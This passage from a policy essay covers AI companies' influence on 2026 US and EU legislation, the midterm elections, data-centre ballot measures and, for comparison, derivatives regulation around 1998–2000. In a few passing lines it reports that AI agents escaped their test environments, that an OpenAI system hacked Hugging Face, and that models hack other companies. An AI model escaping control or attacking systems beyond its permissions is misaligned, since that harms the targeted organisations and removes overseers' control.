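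Obernolte and Trahan's next version was the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors again wanted to avoid a patchwork, and that Obernolte promised the bill would keep America "the global leader in AI". The June draft required companies to disclose mass layoffs related to AI. The sponsors' summary of the July bill, as Ripon Advance describes it, covers audits, incident reports and catastrophic risk but not layoffs. If the sponsors did remove the layoff requirement, they may have been responding to companies, or they may simply have wanted a shorter bill that more members could support.

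The patchwork argument has some merit, since state lawmakers introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025 and a small company cannot easily follow them all. It is weaker for frontier safety. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the California, New York and Illinois laws, which all take much the same approach and apply mainly to companies with large legal teams.

AI companies also disagreed about what states should do. In April 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have limited developers' liability for critical harms if they had published safety reports and had not acted recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill, which defined critical harms as those causing at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Legislators can therefore use such a definition to limit a company's liability for a catastrophe as well as to require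 the company to prevent one.

### Anthropic's two proposals

Anthropic's position appears to have changed during 2026. In its June framework, the company advised Congress not to override state laws unless federal rules were at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. It wanted independent evaluators to examine the most capable models and suggested that the government might license them. To discourage "evaluator shopping", it proposed rating evaluators and randomly assigning the best ones. It also said there should ultimately be a way to block dangerous models and listed several options.

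In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would let the Commerce Department block a model only if it persuaded a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk. The risk would have to meet the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for frontier models, but leave laws on child safety and civil rights in place.

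*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) lists further differences between Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. A court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

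Hashim also thought the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act's provisions for company security, containment failures and automated AI research. But the evaluators would have been weaker than those in Anthropic's June framework, and the preemption looks hard to justify by the test the company had set for Congress. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

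Culpepper predicted that developers would warn about danger in public and work privately on the details of enforcement. The leaked draft fits this prediction well. Hashim explains it more specifically, arguing that Anthropic wanted to protect itself from a government that had already targeted it. Being forced to withdraw its models in June would give the company a reason to want a judge involved even if it sincerely supported regulation. The two explanations are compatible, and in both, the company kept the bill focused on catastrophe while limiting what the government could do about it.

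### The European Union's AI Act

OpenAI was already lobbying against a "high-risk" label in Europe in September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT. It sent European officials a paper on the draft AI Act, which applied the label to uses of AI such as hiring and policing. Some proposed amendments could have extended the label to general-purpose systems. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk by itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses. TIME reported on the paper in June 2023.

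The European Parliament's version of June 2023 did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. OpenAI had requested this, but Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar changes, so the result cannot be attributed to OpenAI alone. Parliament also added duties for "foundation models", the large models on which other products run. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal had no such duties, so OpenAI faced new requirements even though its general-purpose systems were not automatically classed as high-risk.

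In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing those new duties with codes of conduct. The French developer Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha had lobbied against binding rules, and their governments hoped they would become national champions. The final compromise kept binding duties for all general-purpose models and set stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training a model takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The two companies may have influenced their governments' position, but they did not keep binding rules out of the law.

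The European definitions cover more kinds of harm than the American ones. Systemic risk includes serious effects on public health and fundamental rights, and a single death can count as a "serious incident". A chatbot-linked suicide might therefore qualify in Europe, though it would fall far below the American threshold. A broad definition does not guarantee that companies report more. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software, possibly in part because of uncertainty about the definition.

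In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the act's main duties. The Commission let the rules for general-purpose models take effect that August, but in November it proposed postponing the high-risk rules as part of a simplification package. Negotiators for Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed in May 2026 to delay most of the high-risk rules until December 2027. These rules cover hiring software, so Europe postponed its main protections against AI discrimination while its rules on catastrophic risk went ahead. This resembles crowding out, but the technical standards for high-risk systems were also late, and the companies had asked to delay both sets of rules.

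### The bills before Congress in late 2026

By early December 2026 Congress had three major proposals on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws, although the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have. Trahan introduced the revised version without Obernolte.

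The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, is the strictest. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law. In a September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups had asked the Senate for "a strong floor". The table compares the draft with that letter and Anthropic's two proposals.

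| Question | Anthropic, June | Advocacy groups, September | Anthropic, October | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates the models? | Independent evaluators, perhaps licensed | Independent auditors | Evaluators who certify themselves | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Who sets safety standards? | Mostly developers, in their own frameworks | The government | Nobody in government | The government |
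| What happens to state laws? | They stay unless federal rules are strong | They stay | Those on frontier safety largely go | They stay |

The SAFE AI Act most closely matches the advocacy groups' letter. If an earlier request and matching text were enough to prove influence, the groups would have a stronger claim to it than Anthropic. But other events could also have influenced the legislators. That summer, AI agents escaped their test environments and employees warned of disaster, and an election followed. Representative Sara Jacobs mentioned models that hack other companies when she announced the outline. These events may have persuaded the advocates and the sponsors independently.

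The draft would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Amodei asked for such a limit in his late November essay, days before the sponsors released the draft. They had probably started writing it before the essay appeared, although they could have heard the idea privately from Anthropic or its critics. The draft's liability rules also have several possible sources. In July, Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) included a model bill for legislators on strict liability, which makes a developer pay for harm even if it took reasonable care.

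Senator Adam Schiff sponsored the third proposal, the MONITOR Act. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he says he has spent four years learning from experts, companies and researchers and has heard about the threat to humankind "for years". He adds that he is glad the biggest companies want regulation. This is fairly direct evidence that people in the industry helped make catastrophe salient to him. His bill would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. Altman recommended such a requirement in 2023 but called it disastrous in 2025. Companies may be able to interest a legislator in a risk and still have little control over the remedy he chooses.

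Other bills address different risks. The examples below come partly from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) and Tech Policy Press's *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

| Risk | Proposal | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | FRONTIER Act, revised | Have independent organisations assess developers, without binding federal safety standards |
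| | MONITOR Act | Require approval before release |
| | SAFE AI Act | Put government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on the pace of development |
| | AI Kill Switch Act | Make developers able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems |
| Harm to children | Over a dozen House bills | Require age checks or clearer disclosures, among other measures |
| Fraud | AI Fraud Accountability Act | Ban digital impersonation with intent to defraud |
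| Discrimination | AI Civil Rights Act | Require independent tests of algorithms for bias |
| Job loss | Great American AI Act draft | Make companies disclose mass layoffs related to AI |

Congress still proposes laws on present harms, but the three most ambitious plans for a new AI regulator all concentrate on frontier models. The signatories of the advocacy groups' letter, who include Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology, had similar priorities. They gave catastrophic risk as the reason for a federal framework and mentioned children's chatbots near the end, among other measures that deserve attention. These groups may have decided that focusing on catastrophic risk gave them the best chance of getting any AI law through Congress, much as the bail insurers in Idaho settled for addressing secrecy instead of bias.

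All of these bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Some of the most important drafting may happen in private before then. Semafor reports that Klobuchar, Cruz and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, have been working on a safety bill, and Cruz said he aimed to address biological and nuclear threats. AI companies and advocacy groups have already commented on the unpublished text. Any changes they win at this stage will already be in the first public version, so comparing it with later drafts will not reveal them.

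## Before and after: what happened as public attention to AI grew

By the time Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune were drafting their bill in private, many voters had begun to pay attention to AI. Culpepper's theory predicts that companies would have less influence in 2026 than in 2022, when most voters knew little about the subject. Comparing those years gives only a rough test, since AI also changed a great deal. Companies also lost some fights before the public was fully engaged. By April 2026 the effort to stop states from passing their own AI laws had failed twice in Congress, according to TechCentral.ie's *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* (2026).

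### When the public began to worry

Americans grew uneasy about AI well before it mattered in elections. Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked whether people feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who felt more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022, the month after ChatGPT's release, to 52% in August 2023, then levelled off and was 50% in June 2025.

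U.S. workers' fear of losing their jobs to technology has risen in two steps. Gallup found that 15% worried in 2021 that technology would make their jobs obsolete, and 22% did in 2023. The share slipped to 20% before rising to 27% in 2026, as Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*. The question covers all technology, but AI is the most likely reason for the recent increase.

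Data centres became a national issue later. By May 2026, seven in ten Americans opposed a data centre in their area, and 48% of Americans were strongly opposed (Jones, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, 2026). Concern about AI's effects on the environment also grew over the year to September, according to a poll described in PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026). Congress had done little to prompt these concerns, since House hearings on AI had included hardly any witnesses on energy.

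Public concern about risks to children and about catastrophe is harder to date from polls. The clearest signs come from politicians, who passed a series of state laws on companion chatbots in the first half of 2026 and became alarmed about catastrophe that September.

### Opposition and votes

Voters can strongly oppose data centres without voting on the issue. In both the NBC News and CBS News exit polls in November 2026, 76% of voters opposed a data centre in their community. In the CBS poll, 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans were opposed. But estimates of how many people voted on the issue range from 1% to 56%. The table combines figures from *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026), a pollster's newsletter, with one from *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

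| Poll | What voters said | Share |
|---|---|---:|
| NBC News exit poll | AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote | 56% |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centres were "crucial" | About 25% |
| TrueDot, a poll that OpenAI paid for | Data centres were the most important issue | 3% |
| Cygnal, a Republican polling firm | AI drove their vote | 1% |

NBC and the AP let voters call several issues important, whereas TrueDot and Cygnal made voters prioritize among them. NBC's 56% was far below the 90% of voters who said the same of government corruption and the 89% who said it of the cost of living.

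TrueDot also tested how the wording of the question affected the answers. It asked a random half of its 1,952 respondents how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33% said that data centres had influenced their vote. With nearly a thousand people in each half, a 24-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Apparently, many voters will say an issue influenced them if the question assumes that it did.

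Lundry concludes that voters cared mainly about affordability, and that data centres were the visible part of the problem. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) uses the exit polls to argue the opposite. The experiment supports Lundry's conclusion. OpenAI had an interest in a low number, but the gap between two random halves of the same poll does not depend on who paid for the poll.

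Even a 3% share can matter in a close race. Suppose those voters would otherwise have split evenly, but four in five choose the candidate who opposes data centres. That candidate gets 2.4% of the electorate from this group and the opponent gets 0.6%, which moves the margin by 1.8 points. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown ran advertisements calling Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio" and won by about five points. On these assumptions, data centres alone would not explain his victory, but a legislator in a tighter race would have good reason to worry about the issue.

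### Data centres on the ballot

In November 2026 some voters could decide on data centres directly. Lundry tracked 47 local measures in ten states, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46. Mills reports 40 of 41, because other trackers counted the measures differently.

The city council in Wilmington, Ohio, had rezoned about 546 acres for data centres in February, and residents gathered enough signatures to put all four rezonings on the ballot. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but about 80% still voted to overturn each one. The restrictive side lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where 430 people voted on a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. The Harwood ballot did not use the words "data center".

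The restrictive side won an average of 81% on measures about whether people wanted data centres in general, and 79% on measures about a particular project. It averaged only 51% on procedural rules that did not mention data centres.

These towns are not typical of the country, because a measure is more likely to reach the ballot where a developer has made a proposal or residents are already angry. Only about 260,000 people voted across all the measures. Still, 73% of them chose the restrictive side, close to Gallup's national figure of seven in ten, so the towns may not have been very unusual.

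To change how people saw data centres, the industry's AI Infrastructure Coalition had presented them as part of the race with China, and companies promised jobs, but voters had other concerns. In TrueDot's poll, 23% named higher electricity bills as their main worry about data centres, 15% named harms from AI, 15% strain on the grid and 13% water use. Brent Buchanan of Cygnal told a Newsweek webinar that people in focus groups called the buildings "soulless". When moderators explained that data centres support Netflix and GPS, some participants answered that those services already worked fine.

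Politicians noticed the growing public attention to AI. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) describes hard-line positions on data centres in the platforms of the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Gina Hinojosa, who beat Governor Greg Abbott in Texas, had promised to halt new approvals. Democrats did well generally that year and won control of Congress, as Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, so the governors' victories are weak evidence about any one issue.

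Abbott's behaviour is more informative. Andrew Mamo, an adviser to Democratic candidates, said Abbott and Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, had both become more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Mamo thought they were responding to public resistance, though he had not seen their private polls. If structural power were decisive, governors who want investment should have been among the last to change.

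### From lobbying to elections

Some of the AI industry's leaders chose a very public way to exert influence, although Culpepper expects companies to prefer quiet methods. In August 2025 they launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The network advocates light regulation and a single set of national rules. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that it started with about $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna, promised $50 million.

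The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave much more to an associated nonprofit, on the condition that it not spend the money on elections. Such gifts can still free other donors' money for campaigning. By June, groups that favoured safety rules had spent nearly $28 million on elections, and groups that favoured lighter rules had spent $22 million (Fortune, 2026, citing the publication Transformer).

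Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reports that Leading the Future's first three candidates won Republican primaries in March, and CNBC later counted 25 primary winners among the 28 candidates the committee had backed. These wins are weak evidence of its influence, because a committee can raise its success rate by choosing likely winners. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which Leading the Future modelled itself. Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

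The AI networks spent more on the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district than on any other contest. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to defeat Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million to help him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

The safety side spent $15 million, and its best-known champion still lost. Leading the Future could present the loss as a warning to other legislators who write AI laws, but the result is weaker evidence for that. Its side spent less than the safety side, and the winner, Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the district did not choose somebody who wanted to leave the companies alone.

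The table shows some of the other contests in which AI groups spent money. Most of the figures come from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

| Contest | Spending by AI groups | Result in November |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's network: $4.1–4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Rogers lost |
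| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) | Collins lost |
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican), in the primary | Marques lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican), in the primary; Guardrails Alliance, which wants stricter rules: $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |

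The losing candidates in the table are all Republicans, so the national swing to Democrats probably mattered more than their positions on AI. But in South Carolina, the winner, Annie Andrews, had made the industry part of her campaign by calling her opponent "Data Center Darline".

The AI networks became less visible as the campaign went on. The two main networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, by Sledge's count, but by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and ended with just over $20 million unspent. Sledge thinks the networks had realised how unpopular AI was. They may also have found safe seats a better investment, since the winners will serve in Congress whatever the public thinks of AI, and will know who helped them.

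Brockman had also retreated by then. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that he would not complete his promised donations after an intense backlash. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) attributes some of the pressure to OpenAI's own staff. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

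### The executives' appeal to Congress

In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies called for slowing the AI race, a kind of restraint that most industries resist. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier" and that the heads of OpenAI, Google's AI business and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI joined the calls. If companies controlled both which risks legislators took seriously and how legislators responded to them, Congress should have acted quickly.

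According to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), President Trump called efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy" and told reporters, "Whoever wins AI wins." Altman and Brockman are among Trump's biggest donors, according to TechCentral.ie, but their donations do not appear to have persuaded him to support limits. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said he would recall members for a vote "if we had the solution", and proposed a summit instead. Senator Rick Scott, a Republican, said Congress had not managed to balance a budget and doubted that it could deal with AI.

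David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told the companies to slow themselves down if they were so worried. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to a rival, so executives can sincerely want a rule for everyone that they would not follow by themselves. Sacks also suspected the leading companies of using Washington to hold back competitors, and a shared slowdown could do that too. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) suggests another motive. OpenAI and Anthropic were spending money very quickly, and a slowdown would ease the strain.

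The appeal made catastrophe more salient to some politicians. Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan and a Trump ally, said Amodei's warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development". Researchers rarely get such direct evidence of an executive changing a politician's stated position. Rogers then lost his election, so he could not act on that view in the Senate. House Democrats met to discuss what to do, and former President Obama privately urged the party to make AI a priority.

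The executives had much less control over the remedies. Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for violators. Senator Ruben Gallego wanted a select committee with the power to subpoena companies, while Thune and Klobuchar preferred to require tests and reports on catastrophic risks. The companies disagreed too. OpenAI supported the talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, but Gold and Wu report that Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared the talks would let the industry police itself.

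By October the warnings were annoying members of both parties. Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that lawmakers and their staff saw the executives as a political liability and wished they would just build their products safely. Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, said they were "tripping over their own shoelaces" trying to explain AI's value. Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, complained to Amodei about "panic-inducing commentary".

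The Democrats Curi quotes had a different complaint. Representative Ro Khanna objected that Altman was asking the world to accept some bad outcomes for the sake of AI's benefits, and said nobody could trust billionaires to keep people safe. Senator Chris Murphy wanted Democrats to campaign against the industry's political money and its data centres. Curtis and Moreno wanted executives to frighten people less, but that might not have satisfied Khanna and Murphy, who thought people had good reason to be angry.

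### OpenAI's plans after the election

OpenAI responded to its unpopularity with a larger public campaign. Two days before the election, *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) described proposals that OpenAI had been preparing since August. The company planned to ask Congress for mandatory "speed limits" on the most powerful systems, offer agreements to towns near data centres, and propose state laws giving residents a say in how companies build them. It also planned to help workers through disruption and promote global standards.

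Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's public policy work, said a company could chase the moment or "seek to inform the moment via the power of ideas". He expected AI to be the main issue of the 2028 presidential election and hoped to influence how candidates discuss it. This is an open attempt to set the agenda for voters and future presidents as well as members of Congress.

OpenAI also wants people to call its data centres "AI compute campuses". The ballot results give some reason to think a new name could reduce opposition. The restrictive side averaged 76% when the words "data center" appeared on the ballot and 64% when they did not. But the measures without those words also differed in other ways, and several were only about procedures. People who expect higher electricity bills will probably still object once they learn that a "campus" is a data centre.

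Parts of the plan look like concessions, because promising residents more say and supporting mandatory safeguards moved OpenAI towards positions that voters and its critics already held. Bores told the company in October that its proposals were vague and that it ultimately wanted to stop states from regulating.

### Other explanations

Public attention grew while other changes could also have weakened the companies. AI models became much more capable, and that summer an OpenAI system hacked Hugging Face, prompting Senator Josh Hawley to open an investigation. Legislators might have become more willing to restrict AI after the hack even if few voters had heard of it.

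Opposition to data centres owed less to more capable models, since people were worried mainly about their electricity bills. According to Consumer Reports figures that Lundry cites, about 80% of people who had lived in the same home for three years said their bill had gone up. Campaigners then turned the discontent into votes by collecting signatures. Journalists helped make private arguments public, as when Politico published Anthropic's draft bill.

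Employees also changed the debate. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, describes leading researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic challenging their executives. Such dissent reduces a company's influence because politicians who depend on the industry's expertise can now get it from people who disagree with management. Culpepper's theory does not emphasise this effect.

Division among the companies makes the comparison harder to interpret. Public First helped defeat Evans in Colorado, so his loss was a success for one part of the industry. The average influence of AI companies could fall while Anthropic's rose.

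The executives themselves helped draw public attention to AI. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, told the Newsweek webinar that their warnings about job losses and other dangers had reinforced people's anxieties. Mamo made a similar point and added that the executives had failed to explain how AI could help ordinary people. As Morgan and Ibsen would expect, companies helped create the attention but could not keep it on the risks or remedies they preferred.

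### Which predictions held

The theory of quiet politics was most accurate about data centres. Public attention grew, politicians turned to a risk that the industry wanted to play down, and the industry lost nearly every local vote. The rival prediction, that companies would campaign in public and often win, did poorly in 2026, though OpenAI's campaign had only begun.

Structural power had more effect in the White House than in small towns. Trump treated AI as a race that the country had to win, while town residents weighed the jobs and tax revenue against their power bills and the view. A government's dependence on the industry seems to protect companies most where officials are responsible for national growth and security.

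Mark Smith's prediction that a united industry would meet strong opposition has only partial support. The leaders of rival companies agreed in September that the race should slow down, but made no progress that month. However, Smith expects opposition because voters care about the subject, while the main obstacle here was a president who wanted AI to advance quickly.

Culpepper also predicts that companies keep their influence over technical details as long as the public isn't paying attention. The 50-casualty threshold in both SB 53 and Anthropic's leaked draft offers a small test of this prediction, since it drew a backlash when the draft appeared in 2026. Greater public attention could explain the backlash, but so could the threshold's appearance in a bill that Anthropic had written for itself, alongside a clause that would override state laws.

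## Finance: derivatives, the 2008 crisis and the years after

Voters began to follow AI closely only recently, so we can't yet tell how the companies' influence will change when that interest fades. In finance, public attention has already risen and faded. Officials and bankers settled the rules for derivatives in the late 1990s, while the public paid no attention. The 2008 crisis and a televised hearing then made banks a target of public criticism, but the banks later won back part of what they had lost.

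### Born's questions

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of corn. Suppose a company has borrowed $100 million at a market rate, currently 6%. In a contract called a swap, it can agree to pay a bank a fixed 6% on $100 million and receive the market rate in return. If the market rate rises to 8%, the bank pays the company a net $2 million a year, which covers the extra interest on its loan.

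Companies could buy similar protection on exchanges supervised by a small federal agency, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), or negotiate it privately, "over the counter". *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000* (Jickling, 2003) explains that no agency had comprehensive oversight of the private market, which had grown up in the 1980s. By mid-1997 three common types of private contract covered $28.7 trillion, 62% more than eighteen months earlier. That sum overstates the amount at stake, since the company and the bank in the example never exchange the $100 million itself. The CFTC's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998) put the contracts' market value at over $860 billion, using an official estimate of 3% of the sum covered.

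At an April 1998 meeting of the heads of the main financial agencies, CFTC chair Brooksley Born raised the question of whether exemptions the agency had granted in 1993 still suited the derivatives market. Project On Government Oversight's *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives* describes handwritten notes of the meeting. The note-taker is unknown and may not have recorded the exact words. According to the notes, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, formerly of Goldman Sachs, said the financial community was "petrified". His deputy, Lawrence Summers, said regulators and the industry saw the CFTC's stance as "disastrous for markets". Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan worried that the market "could flee to London".

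Born went ahead on 7 May with a "concept release", essentially a long list of questions for public comment. The CFTC wrote that it had "no preconceived result in mind", invited evidence for looser rules as well as tighter ones, and left every existing exemption in force. The same day, Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt (1998) announced "grave concerns" in *Joint Statement by Treasury Secretary Robert E. Rubin* and questioned whether the CFTC had authority over the market. Arthur Levitt chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. Within a month the three men had asked Congress to bar the CFTC temporarily from making new rules on swaps.

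This is a clear case of what Bachrach and Baratz called nondecision-making, because the officials were trying to stop an agency from raising a question. Sarah Rosen, a White House adviser, pointed out the weakness in their position in an internal email, writing, "By this argument, we could never discuss possible regulation of any market." The April notes also show that the officials had the industry's fears in mind before Born published anything, which is better evidence of influence than a later match between the officials' views and the industry's would be.

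### The risks officials took seriously

The officials worried mainly about legal uncertainty, and they had reason to. The law generally required futures contracts to trade on exchanges, and the CFTC had no power to exempt swaps based on certain securities. If a court decided that swaps were futures, some of them could be illegal and unenforceable, and a company that had lost money on such a swap might refuse to pay.

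The officials also feared that business would move abroad. In *Treasury Deputy Secretary Lawrence H. Summers Testimony Before the Senate Committee*, Summers told senators on 30 July that "derivatives business is beginning to be shifted abroad", citing his discussions with market participants. One of his examples was a software company "said to have" chosen Britain because American rules seemed unstable. The dealers knew best where they planned to do business, but they also clearly stood to benefit if officials believed it would leave.

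Legislators heard the same thing. InvestmentNews reports that James Leach, who chaired the House Banking Committee, said the release suggested "costly new regulation" to people in the market. He also thought the CFTC, which mainly oversaw farm commodities, knew less about finance than the agencies opposing it.

Officials gave much less weight to linked failures, in which one firm's collapse brings down others. Private contracts could cause such failures. Suppose a dealer promises to pay Bank X $10 billion if many mortgages default, and buys the same protection from Bank Y. The dealer appears to have no risk. But if the mortgages default and Bank Y fails, the dealer owes $10 billion and receives nothing. If the dealer has only $4 billion, it fails too, and Bank X loses $6 billion because a bank it may never have dealt with failed.

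Greenspan (1998), in *The Commodity Exchange Act and OTC derivatives*, argued that professional traders could protect themselves by checking each other's finances, setting credit limits and demanding collateral. These precautions work well against the risk of choosing a bad trading partner, but less well in the example, where Bank X could have checked the dealer carefully and still known nothing about Bank Y. Greenspan was aware that the system might be fragile. Born (1998), in *Testimony of Brooksley Born, Chairperson, Commodity Futures Trading Commission*, quoted Greenspan's remark of 7 May, the day of the joint statement, that nobody would know how vulnerable the market was "until we have it really tested". In July he told senators that derivatives losses would "mushroom" in the next serious downturn, but that he saw no reason to doubt the market's underlying stability.

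Summers told the same hearing that there were two grounds for regulating financial instruments: protecting small investors and preventing price manipulation. By those standards, a swap between two large banks looked harmless. He briefly mentioned the question of whether derivatives could worsen a sudden market decline. The narrow choice of grounds came partly from the law itself, which Congress had written for grain futures. Anyone considering whether to apply it to swaps would naturally have thought about manipulation, such as cornering the wheat market.

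| Risk | How senior officials treated it, 1998–1999 | Remedy they preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Courts refuse to enforce contracts | Urgent | Stop the CFTC from acting, then exclude most financial swaps from the law by statute |
| Business moves to London | Already beginning | The same |
| Fraud and manipulation | Minor among professionals, real for small investors | New powers over dealers who sold currency contracts to the public |
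| Linked failures | Possible, but manageable through private discipline and bank supervision | Remove legal obstacles to clearing houses |

Born also put other risks ahead of linked failures. Most of her evidence on losses concerned customers who had misunderstood their contracts or accused dealers of deceiving them, including 360 cases that government auditors had counted. She gave the danger to the whole financial system a few sentences. Linked failures therefore did not dominate the agenda to begin with, and the industry did not have to displace them.

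### A warning and a law

Less than two months after Greenspan's testimony, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed. Born called the episode a "wakeup call" in testimony to a House committee on 1 October (CFTC, 1998). She said the fund's capital had reportedly fallen below $1 billion while its derivatives covered $1.25 trillion. The CFTC received daily reports of the fund's trades on American exchanges, but no federal regulator received reports of its private contracts. The fund's lenders often did not know how much it owed to others.

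Congress responded that October by putting a six-month ban on new CFTC swaps rules into a spending bill. The Securities Industry Association's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Concept Release* (1998), a letter dated three weeks after the fund's rescue, still argued that recent market developments did not justify Born's questions. The association also said only Congress should decide whether to regulate swaps, a position the Treasury had already taken.

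The near-collapse had many features of a focusing event, but few voters had a reason to care, because the fund's investors were rich and its creditors rescued it with about $3.6 billion of their own money. Several congressional committees did hold hearings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Systemic Risk And The Long-Term Capital Management Rescue* (1999). In the same report, the Service told legislators that economists disagreed about whether systemic risk, meaning linked failures, existed. At a U.S. Senate hearing in February 2000, the chair of the Agriculture Committee recalled asking for a study of derivatives partly because of the fund and partly because the CFTC might act "unilaterally".

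The heads of the four agencies, who made up the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, delivered that study in November 1999, after Born had left office. *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* (1999) recommended excluding most financial swaps between sophisticated parties from the act, to remove a "cloud of legal uncertainty" that could drive business offshore. By this time the officials did discuss systemic risk, and they proposed to reduce it by making it legal to run clearing houses for swaps, which stand between the two sides of a trade and pool the losses if one side fails. Clearing houses do help with the problem in the invented example, and the officials wanted regulators to supervise them, but nobody would have to use one. Because the officials treated systemic risk as a matter of removing legal obstacles to clearing, it became another argument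 for less regulation.

Congress followed this general approach in the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which it passed in December 2000 as part of another large spending bill. According to Jickling, exchanges and the private dealers they competed with had both portrayed themselves as vulnerable to foreign rivals. The private market then grew from $95.2 trillion at the end of 2000 to $672.6 trillion in June 2008.

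### How much the industry decided

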